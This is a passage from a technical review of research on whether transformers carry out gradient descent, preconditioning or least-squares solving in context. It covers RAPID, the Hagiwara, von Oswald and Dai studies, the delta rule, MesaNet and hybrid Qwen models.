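has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so κ = 9. Adding a quarter of each equation to the other changes the eigenvalues to 1.01 and 0.31, and κ falls to 3.2. If the inner product were +0.8, the same operation would *raise* κ to 25. It therefore matters which equations a layer combines. When γ is negative, softmax gives the most weight to the smallest inner products, and a positive α then adds those equations. Reversing both signs also works, because the layer then subtracts the equations with the largest inner products.

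In 80% of the trained layers, α and γ had opposite signs and α was between −1 and 1. In the median such layer, κ fell for 95.5% of the test prompts. The rotations help by creating negative inner products where there were none. For example, reversing the sign of one equation turns an inner product of +0.8 into −0.8.

The transformer builds up its prediction as in EAGLE. It subtracts combinations of the example inputs from the query, and subtracts the same combinations of their labels from the query's label entry.

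On the same test prompts, the errors of independently trained 30-layer models correlated at about 0.8 with each other, but below 0.5 with the errors of gradient descent or conjugate gradient after 30 steps. The models had apparently learned a shared method that was neither of these.

The rotations were part of the network in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary softmax transformers work this way. The rotations also let the network compute more, because after the rotation back an example can enter the sum with either sign, even though softmax weights are always positive. The simple two-number form is partly a result of the rotations, but they didn't determine the signs of α and γ, and those signs improve the conditioning.

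### From the trained model to RAPID

Lutz and colleagues turned the idea into RAPID, a preconditioner for any symmetric positive definite matrix, which runs without a transformer. Each step applies a random rotation that is fast to compute, then finds the smallest off-diagonal entry in every row. If that entry in row i is in column j, the step adds a small multiple of row j to row i, then does the same with the columns. The user can stop after any step, and the product of the steps so far is a valid preconditioner.

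They tested it on 31 matrices from SuiteSparse, a public collection, with dimensions between 100 and 6,000. The starting point was each matrix after a standard rescaling of its diagonal. RAPID lowered the condition number of all 31 at every number of steps they tried. The averages were:

| RAPID steps | Condition number | Conjugate gradient iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94,992 | 266 |
| 10 | 82,688 | 251 |
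| 100 | 35,443 | 145 |
| 500 | 4,600 | 41 |

A RAPID step takes about as much computation as one iteration of conjugate gradient, times a logarithmic factor. Running 500 steps to save 225 iterations per system is therefore worthwhile only if the user has at least three systems with the same matrix, and probably more. Lutz and colleagues leave a comparison of running times to later work.

The convergence proof covers a slower variant, with uniformly random rotations and each row's partner chosen from a small block. The expected number of steps to reach a fixed condition number κ grows roughly in proportion to the dimension and to the logarithm of the initial κ. In tests with 2,048 dimensions, choosing partners from a block reduced κ by 27% to 55% after 500 steps, while choosing them without that restriction reduced it by about 99%.

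RAPID also differs from the transformer it is based on. The transformer spreads its attention over all the equations, with α mostly close to 1 in magnitude, whereas RAPID picks one row at a time and, in 1,024 dimensions, adds at most about 12% of it. RAPID's success shows that the idea is useful, but doesn't confirm the account of how the transformer works.

### Closed-form answers for a straight line

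For one input variable, least squares has a short formula. If the inputs have mean x̄ and variance v, the labels have mean ȳ, and their covariance is c, then the prediction at u is

$$
\bar y+\frac{c}{v}\,(u-\bar x).
$$

*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) gives weights for two layers of linear attention that compute this almost exactly. The first layer subtracts the means and the second computes c and v. Layer normalisation then divides c by v. A column with entries v, εc, −εc and −v has mean zero and, for tiny ε, a standard deviation of v/√2. Dividing by the standard deviation turns εc into √2·εc/v, and the output weights remove the factor √2·ε.

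This version treats the query as an extra example with label zero, so it is accurate only for long prompts. It also didn't fully explain the trained network. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) added the mask that removes the query from the sums. Two of the study's ten trained networks showed the expected division in the normalisation step, and Hagiwara took apart the more accurate one.

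Hagiwara fitted this network's predictions with a weighted sum of nine candidate terms and a constant, with an R² of 0.99997. The weights on the formula's three terms, ȳ, cu/v and −cx̄/v, were within 0.003 of 1, and no other weight exceeded 0.02. Inside the network, the query's position supplied the slope, and the 50 example positions supplied most of the rest.

Gradient descent would pass the same test, so this result is not decisive. Hagiwara reports that four well-tuned gradient steps on the slope have an average squared error of 0.000061, compared with 0.000058 for the network. The predictions have a variance of about 2, so the formula would also fit the gradient-descent predictions with an R² of at least 0.99997. With 50 standard normal inputs in every prompt, v is always close to 1, so dividing by it makes little difference.

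Testing on inputs with twice the spread would distinguish gradient descent from the closed formula. The variance would be about 4, so a gradient step suited to v = 1 would multiply the slope's error by 1 − 4 = −3. After four steps the error would be 81 times as large, while the closed formula would still be exact. So far, the correlation inside the normalisation step supports the closed formula better than the predictions do, but only in two networks in ten. Training also favoured the formula, because the targets were the least-squares predictions themselves rather than noisy labels.

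### Choosing what to measure next

Extra layers do not necessarily perform extra solver steps. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) proposes that the output of one layer can determine what the next layer measures. In its example, w is a sum of directions along one path through a branching tree. A ten-level tree has 1,023 directions, but only ten matter in any one prompt. A deep model can measure the first direction, use the result to select a branch, and measure only that branch in the next layer. A single-layer model has to fix all its measurements in advance.

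If w is Gaussian, the early results don't affect which measurement is best next, so one wide layer does as well as several narrow ones that collect the same total amount of information. This is compatible with the layer counts for linear systems because the theory assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and an unlimited number of examples, so there is no ill-conditioned system to solve.

Part of the evidence for this account comes from Raj and Reddy, who altered the intermediate summary of the prompt in trained linear-attention models and found that the summary controlled which information later layers collected.

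### Mesa-optimisation in sequence models

The models so far were trained on ready-made labelled examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) asked whether similar algorithms appear when a model is trained only to predict the next item of a sequence. They take the term "mesa-optimiser" from Hubinger and colleagues, who use it for a trained model that itself optimises an objective. Training, the outer optimisation, adjusts the weights, while the inner optimisation happens during a forward pass and adjusts a temporary model that exists only in the token vectors.

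In the simplest task, each sequence had its own random matrix, and each state was that matrix times the previous state, plus noise. A good predictor has to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far. It can do this by least squares if it first pairs consecutive states as examples, with $s_1$ as the input and $s_2$ as the target, then $s_2$ as the input and $s_3$ as the target, and so on.

The first layer of trained seven-layer softmax models did pair each item with the previous one. Its attention went almost entirely to those two items, and a linear probe could recover the previous item from its output almost perfectly. When the model saw only part of each state, predicting well required more than one earlier item, and the probes could recover several.

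For the later layers, von Oswald and colleagues first studied linear attention with the pairs already formed. A single trained layer took one gradient step almost exactly. A six-layer model could be described with 16 numbers per head in each layer instead of 3,200 weights, with almost no loss in accuracy. The formula was hard to interpret, so they turned to probes. Probes at deeper layers were better at recovering the next item, and also at recovering the current item multiplied by $(SS^\top+I/\lambda)^{-1}$, where the columns of S are the earlier items and 1/λ sets the ridge penalty. The layers seem to improve the prediction and the conditioning together, a combination that Lutz and colleagues later found in the weights.

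Complete softmax transformers gave similar results. As the context grew, the errors of models with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to match the models, which makes a coincidence less likely, though this still compares only errors. They could also replace any one softmax layer after the first with linear attention, with little loss in performance, when the states had enough dimensions. This counts against the idea that the models look up the most similar earlier item and copy what followed it, because doing so requires sharply focused attention.

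The inner objective comes from training and may not suit a new task. When von Oswald and colleagues gave the sequence models ordinary regression prompts, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, the error rose at first and then fell as examples accumulated. The models could therefore learn a kind of task they had never trained on. But their first layer pairs all neighbours, including $y_1$ with $x_2$, so n examples bring n − 1 false pairs. Least squares on the same overlapping pairs showed the same early rise in error. Tuning a single separator token to place between the examples improved the predictions considerably. Language models sometimes show a similar early rise, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest false pairs as one possible cause.

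## Do language models learn from their prompts in this way?

The small transformers in the previous sections were trained on sequences that resembled their test prompts. Language models are trained on text, where long lists of input-output pairs from a single function are rare. For this reason, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) that the constructions offer little support for the idea that language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent.

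Numbers are also harder for a language model to use. It receives them as tokens from a vocabulary, and its training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct token. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) points out that neither the tokens nor the loss directly encodes numerical distance. If the correct digit is 7, probability placed on 8 raises the loss as much as probability placed on 1. A least-squares solver inside such a model would first need layers that turn digits into magnitudes.

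The model may also recognise a familiar task instead of fitting a new one, as in the translation example at the start of the report. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which examples improved performance even when their labels were random. Random labels would ruin a least-squares fit, but the examples still show the model what kind of input and answer to expect.

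Recognition can't be the whole explanation when the function is new. Akata and colleagues sampled random functions of one to four variables, gave Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy examples as text, and asked for the next value. The models' errors were close to those of Gaussian process regression, which solves a linear system because it is kernel ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance. Their errors were also much lower than those of a rule that copies the value of the nearest example.

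However, the nearest-example rule is easy to beat. The paper states a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. At these values, always answering 0 has an average error of 0.036, while copying the nearest example gives between 0.036 and 0.050. In four dimensions, the examples are so far apart that even Gaussian process regression can hardly improve on answering 0. The one-dimensional results are more informative, but they are only comparisons of errors, which aren't enough to identify an algorithm.

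On real tables of data, language models did worse. In *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025), good classical methods explained over 95% of the variance, while most language models explained far less and some did worse than always predicting the mean.

### Prompting as implicit fine-tuning

The best-known claim about language models themselves dates from 2022. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, start from the fact that a gradient step on a linear layer adds a sum of products $e_ix_i^\top$ to its weights, where $x_i$ is an input and $e_i$ an error signal. If we drop the softmax, attention to the examples contributes

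$$
\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q)=\Big(\sum_i v_ik_i^\top\Big)q ,
$$

with $k_i$, $v_i$ and $q$ for the keys, values and query. The examples thus have the same effect as adding $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ to a weight matrix. Dai and colleagues conclude that in-context learning works like fine-tuning, in which training on the examples changes the model's own weights.

The identity holds for any values $v_i$, including those from random weights. The sum is a gradient step on a particular loss only if the values are that loss's error signals, and Dai and colleagues treat them as error signals by analogy. Their case therefore depends on experiments comparing prompting with fine-tuning in two GPT models on six classification datasets.

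For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in the prompt. Prompting also gave the right answer in 86% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. Since prompting was right 76% of the time overall, most of this overlap could occur without a shared mechanism. Dai and colleagues also measured how prompting and fine-tuning changed the attention outputs. The cosine similarity between the two changes averaged 0.19, compared with about 0 for random changes.

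*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) identifies a flaw in this measure. It scales the output vectors to length 1 before subtracting, so the subtraction doesn't fully remove the original output. As a result, two unrelated random changes, each √3 times as long as the original output, score 0.25. Without the scaling, the average score fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

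Deutch and colleagues then ran the comparison on untrained models, which can't learn in context. These scored 0.09 on average over five datasets, the same as trained models. But the trained models scored higher on a similar measure for attention weights, at 0.22 compared with 0.15.

They also point out that fine-tuning uses information that a forward pass doesn't have. The gradient for layer 5 depends on all the layers above it, while in-context learning can change the output of layer 5 only through the layers below. When they trained each layer on its own prediction instead, the similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

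This objection doesn't apply to the constructions of von Oswald and colleagues or Bai and colleagues. Those transformers run gradient descent on a small model w stored in the token vectors, and the gradient for w doesn't depend on later layers. Evidence against implicit fine-tuning of the whole network therefore doesn't count against a small solver inside it.

### Does the order of the examples matter?

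Full-batch gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) had already found that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues argue from this that language models don't learn from their prompts by gradient descent.

The objection applies less to Dai and colleagues' version, because they fine-tune on one example at a time, in the order of the prompt. Shen and colleagues also tested fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which can depend on order. With LLaMA-7B and eight examples from a news dataset, changing the order of the examples affected the prompted model considerably more than the fine-tuned ones.

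Order can also matter to a transformer that stores residuals in the labels, because the residuals are distorted when each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as described earlier. For the examples (1, 3) and (2, 5), the query 4 and a step size of 0.2, two full-batch steps predict 7.8. With the restriction, the prediction is 8.20 if (1, 3) comes first and 8.28 if (2, 5) does. Consistent with this explanation, *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found that models with this restriction were more sensitive to order than models whose prompt tokens can attend to each other in both directions.

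Order sensitivity therefore rules out exact full-batch gradient descent, but not approximate or sequential versions. The example shows only a small effect, though, and doesn't explain the large effects in LLaMA.

Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed weights are implausible. At LLaMA's dimensions, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, while LLaMA's real matrices are much denser. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating all the token vectors, and the weights to match, fills in the zeros without changing the computation. During part of GPT-J's training, the model's ability to learn in context stayed about the same while its weights kept changing. This is also possible if many different sets of weights compute the same step.

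Shen and colleagues' direct comparison is harder to dismiss. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the prompt's examples, updating either the full model or only the value matrix of one layer, and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those of the original model given the prompt. When the same examples were prompted in two different orders, the original model's predictions agreed with each other more than either set agreed with the fine-tuned models' predictions. However, the researchers guessed which layer might contain a small inner model, and they note that they couldn't search all the possibilities.

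The dispute hasn't ended. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey, calls the idea that each layer takes one gradient step "a still-debated hypothesis".

### Extracting an algorithm from pretrained models

A more direct approach is to give a language model a task that several known algorithms can solve, then look inside the model for their intermediate results. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, July 2026), by a different group from the 2022 paper, did this with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states, and each state emits letters with its own probabilities. The task is to predict the next letter from the previous letters alone.

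Dai and colleagues tested 12 open-weight language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in 75 settings, on sequences of up to about 4,000 letters. In most settings, the predictions approached those of an ideal observer who knows all the probabilities. The candidate algorithms were:

| Algorithm | How it predicts the next letter |
|---|---|
| Linear n-gram | linear regression on the last n letters |
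| Non-linear n-gram | a separate prediction for every possible sequence of n letters |
| Spectral | an estimate of the hidden state, updated with statistics on pairs and triples of letters |
| Baum–Welch | repeated re-estimation of the hidden model's probabilities |

With a four-letter alphabet and n = 4, the linear version has 16 inputs and the non-linear version distinguishes 256 sequences. No algorithm matched the language models in every setting. Dai and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch because it was already accurate on short sequences, where the language models were not.

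When the hidden model always emitted the same letter, most of the language models, unlike any of the candidates, failed to keep predicting it. Dai and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training on text, and they left this case out of the later analysis.

They then examined Qwen3-1.7B. For each layer, they kept the few directions in which its vectors varied most and trained a linear probe to predict each algorithm's current estimate from them. To test whether the model used this estimate, they ran the model on one sequence, changed its internal vector so that the probe gave the estimate for another sequence, and checked whether the predicted letter changed to match.

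The n-gram estimate had the strongest effect overall. In a setting where the hidden state changes slowly and the letters are noisy, an estimate based only on the last letter was easy to decode, but changing it had almost no effect on the predictions, while changing the n-gram estimate with n = 4 did alter them. In the same setting, the language model's predictions converged to those of the linear n-gram method by position 64, while the spectral and last-letter predictions still lagged at position 4,096. In a setting with faster changes and clearer letters, all of these methods came close to the ideal observer by position 1,024, so the methods could no longer be distinguished by their predictions.

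For the probes, Dai and colleagues computed the n-gram estimate by ridge regression on the letters so far, which is a linear solve. The intervention changes the finished estimate, and the language model could have reached a similar estimate by counting which letters followed similar sequences, so the experiment doesn't show that the model performs a linear solve. The n-gram estimate is also a prediction of the next letter, so it is perhaps unsurprising that changing it changes the output. The experiment is good evidence that the model relies on a short window of recent letters, but weaker evidence for Dai and colleagues' conclusion that the computation is "gradient-descent-like".

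Their proof leaves this gap open. It shows that some transformer with depth of order log n can run T steps of gradient descent for the non-linear version, where T is at most of order log n. The construction compares the last n letters with every earlier stretch of n letters and counts what followed the matches. The gradient depends only on these counts, and an MLP then approximates each step. The proof still uses about one layer per step and, like the earlier ones, shows only that such a transformer exists.

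The corresponding argument for the spectral method has a gap. It replaces the inverse of a matrix P with the single power $(I-P)^k$, whereas the standard approximation is the sum $I+(I-P)+\dots+(I-P)^k$, which amounts to Richardson iteration. The number of terms needed depends on how well conditioned P is, but the stated depth does not account for this.

### The delta rule

Some language models contain a learning algorithm by design. An attention layer without softmax can summarise all earlier tokens in a matrix Φ, to which each token adds $vk^\top$, where k is its key and v its value. The layer then returns Φq for the query q. Φ has a fixed size, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, but similar keys interfere with each other.

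The delta rule, used in an architecture called DeltaNet, corrects for what Φ already predicts:

$$
\Phi\leftarrow\Phi+\beta\,(v-\Phi k)\,k^\top .
$$

The DeltaNet update is exactly one gradient descent step of size β on the squared error ½‖v − Φk‖² for the latest token. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the old Φ by a factor between 0 and 1, so that older associations fade.

Suppose the key (1, 0) comes with the value 3, and then the key (0.6, 0.8) comes with the value 5. Starting from zero with β = 1, the layer afterwards returns:

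| Rule | Φ | At (1, 0), correct value 3 | At (0.6, 0.8), correct value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding $vk^\top$ | (6, 4) | 6 | 6.8 |
| Delta rule | (4.92, 2.56) | 4.92 | 5 |
| Least squares | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |

The delta rule stores the latest pair exactly but disturbs the earlier one. To fit both, it would need to go through the pairs repeatedly, but a layer reads each token only once.

### Solving the whole regression inside a layer

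In their 2023 paper on mesa-optimisation, von Oswald and colleagues proposed the mesa-layer, which finds the least-squares solution for all tokens so far at every position. With a ridge penalty Λ, its output is

$$
G\,(H+\Lambda)^{-1}q,\qquad G=\sum_i v_ik_i^\top,\qquad H=\sum_i k_ik_i^\top .
$$

A new token changes H only by $kk^\top$, so a classical formula can update the inverse without solving the system again. But each update depends on the previous one, so the layer can't process all positions in parallel during training. At 400 million parameters, this made training about ten times slower. The formula also becomes numerically unstable if the layer forgets old tokens.

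von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, avoid both problems by using conjugate gradient to solve $(H+\Lambda)q^*=q$ separately at each position. The expensive part of each step is multiplying H by a search direction p, and

$$
Hp=\sum_i k_i\,(k_i^\top p)
$$

is linear attention with the keys as values. Existing fast code for linear attention can therefore run the solver for many positions at once.

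They trained language models with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, changing only the type of layer. On a collection of books, the perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is lower for better models, was 11.00 with DeltaNet, 10.81 with Gated DeltaNet and 10.71 with MesaNet. Scores on tasks that depend on the context were as follows:

| | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet | Softmax transformer |
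|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning over longer text | 43.9 | 44.8 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Recalling facts from the prompt | 40.5 | 39.5 | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 7.9 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 7.0 |

Solving the regression exactly works modestly better than taking one gradient step per token. MesaNet beats the softmax transformer at unscrambling words but recalls far fewer facts. A softmax layer keeps every earlier token available, while the mesa-layer compresses them into two matrices of fixed size.

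The improvement also requires more computation, because a layer that runs k conjugate gradient steps does roughly k times as much arithmetic as linear attention. The models used 30 steps, but stopping each solve once its error was small enough gave the same accuracy with about nine on average. The number of steps needed varies because the systems have different condition numbers. In nearly every layer, most heads had a low, constant condition number, while one or two had a high one that grew with the length of the text. The extra arithmetic slows text generation less than proportionally, because moving data takes up much of the time.

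### Released models with a built-in learning rule

Delta-rule layers are now used outside research models. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) reports that the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models use Gated DeltaNet in three of every four blocks and softmax attention in the rest.

These models do take gradient steps as they read a prompt, but the steps need not fit the user's task. The layer fits values to keys, and a token's key and value come from learned matrices. The steps fit regression examples in the prompt only if earlier layers have put each x into a key and its y into the matching value.

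Saka tested language models that take further gradient steps on their own weights while they read. After every 128 tokens, the method takes one step to reduce the loss on those tokens, changing part of the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. On books, this lowered the loss of softmax models by 5% to 8%, but the gain was below 1% for the two hybrid Qwen models tested. Saka's explanation is that the delta-rule layers already do most of this adapting. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the type of attention, because Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 are different generations and may differ in other ways.

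The results also bear on the claim that prompting is implicit fine-tuning. For Qwen3-1.7B, extending the context from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens left the loss unchanged at 3.09, while gradient steps with the short context lowered it to 2.92. But when questions depended on facts outside the short context, the full context helped, and gradient steps on the whole document recovered none of the lost accuracy. In softmax models, reading a text and training on it had different effects. Saka's tests used long documents, though, not lists of labelled examples.

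These built-in solvers don't show that ordinary attention learns to solve linear systems. The mesa-layer's code performs a regression whatever the weights are, so even an untrained MesaNet solves its systems, and training changes only what goes into them. The code for ordinary attention computes weighted averages, so any solver has to come from the trained weights.

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed the mesa-layer partly as a test. If ordinary transformers spend several layers approximating a least-squares solution, a single layer that computes it should improve them. But such a layer could also help a transformer that had no solver, by giving it a new ability. The improvement therefore can't show whether ordinary transformers contain a solver, which requires experiments on the ordinary transformers themselves.
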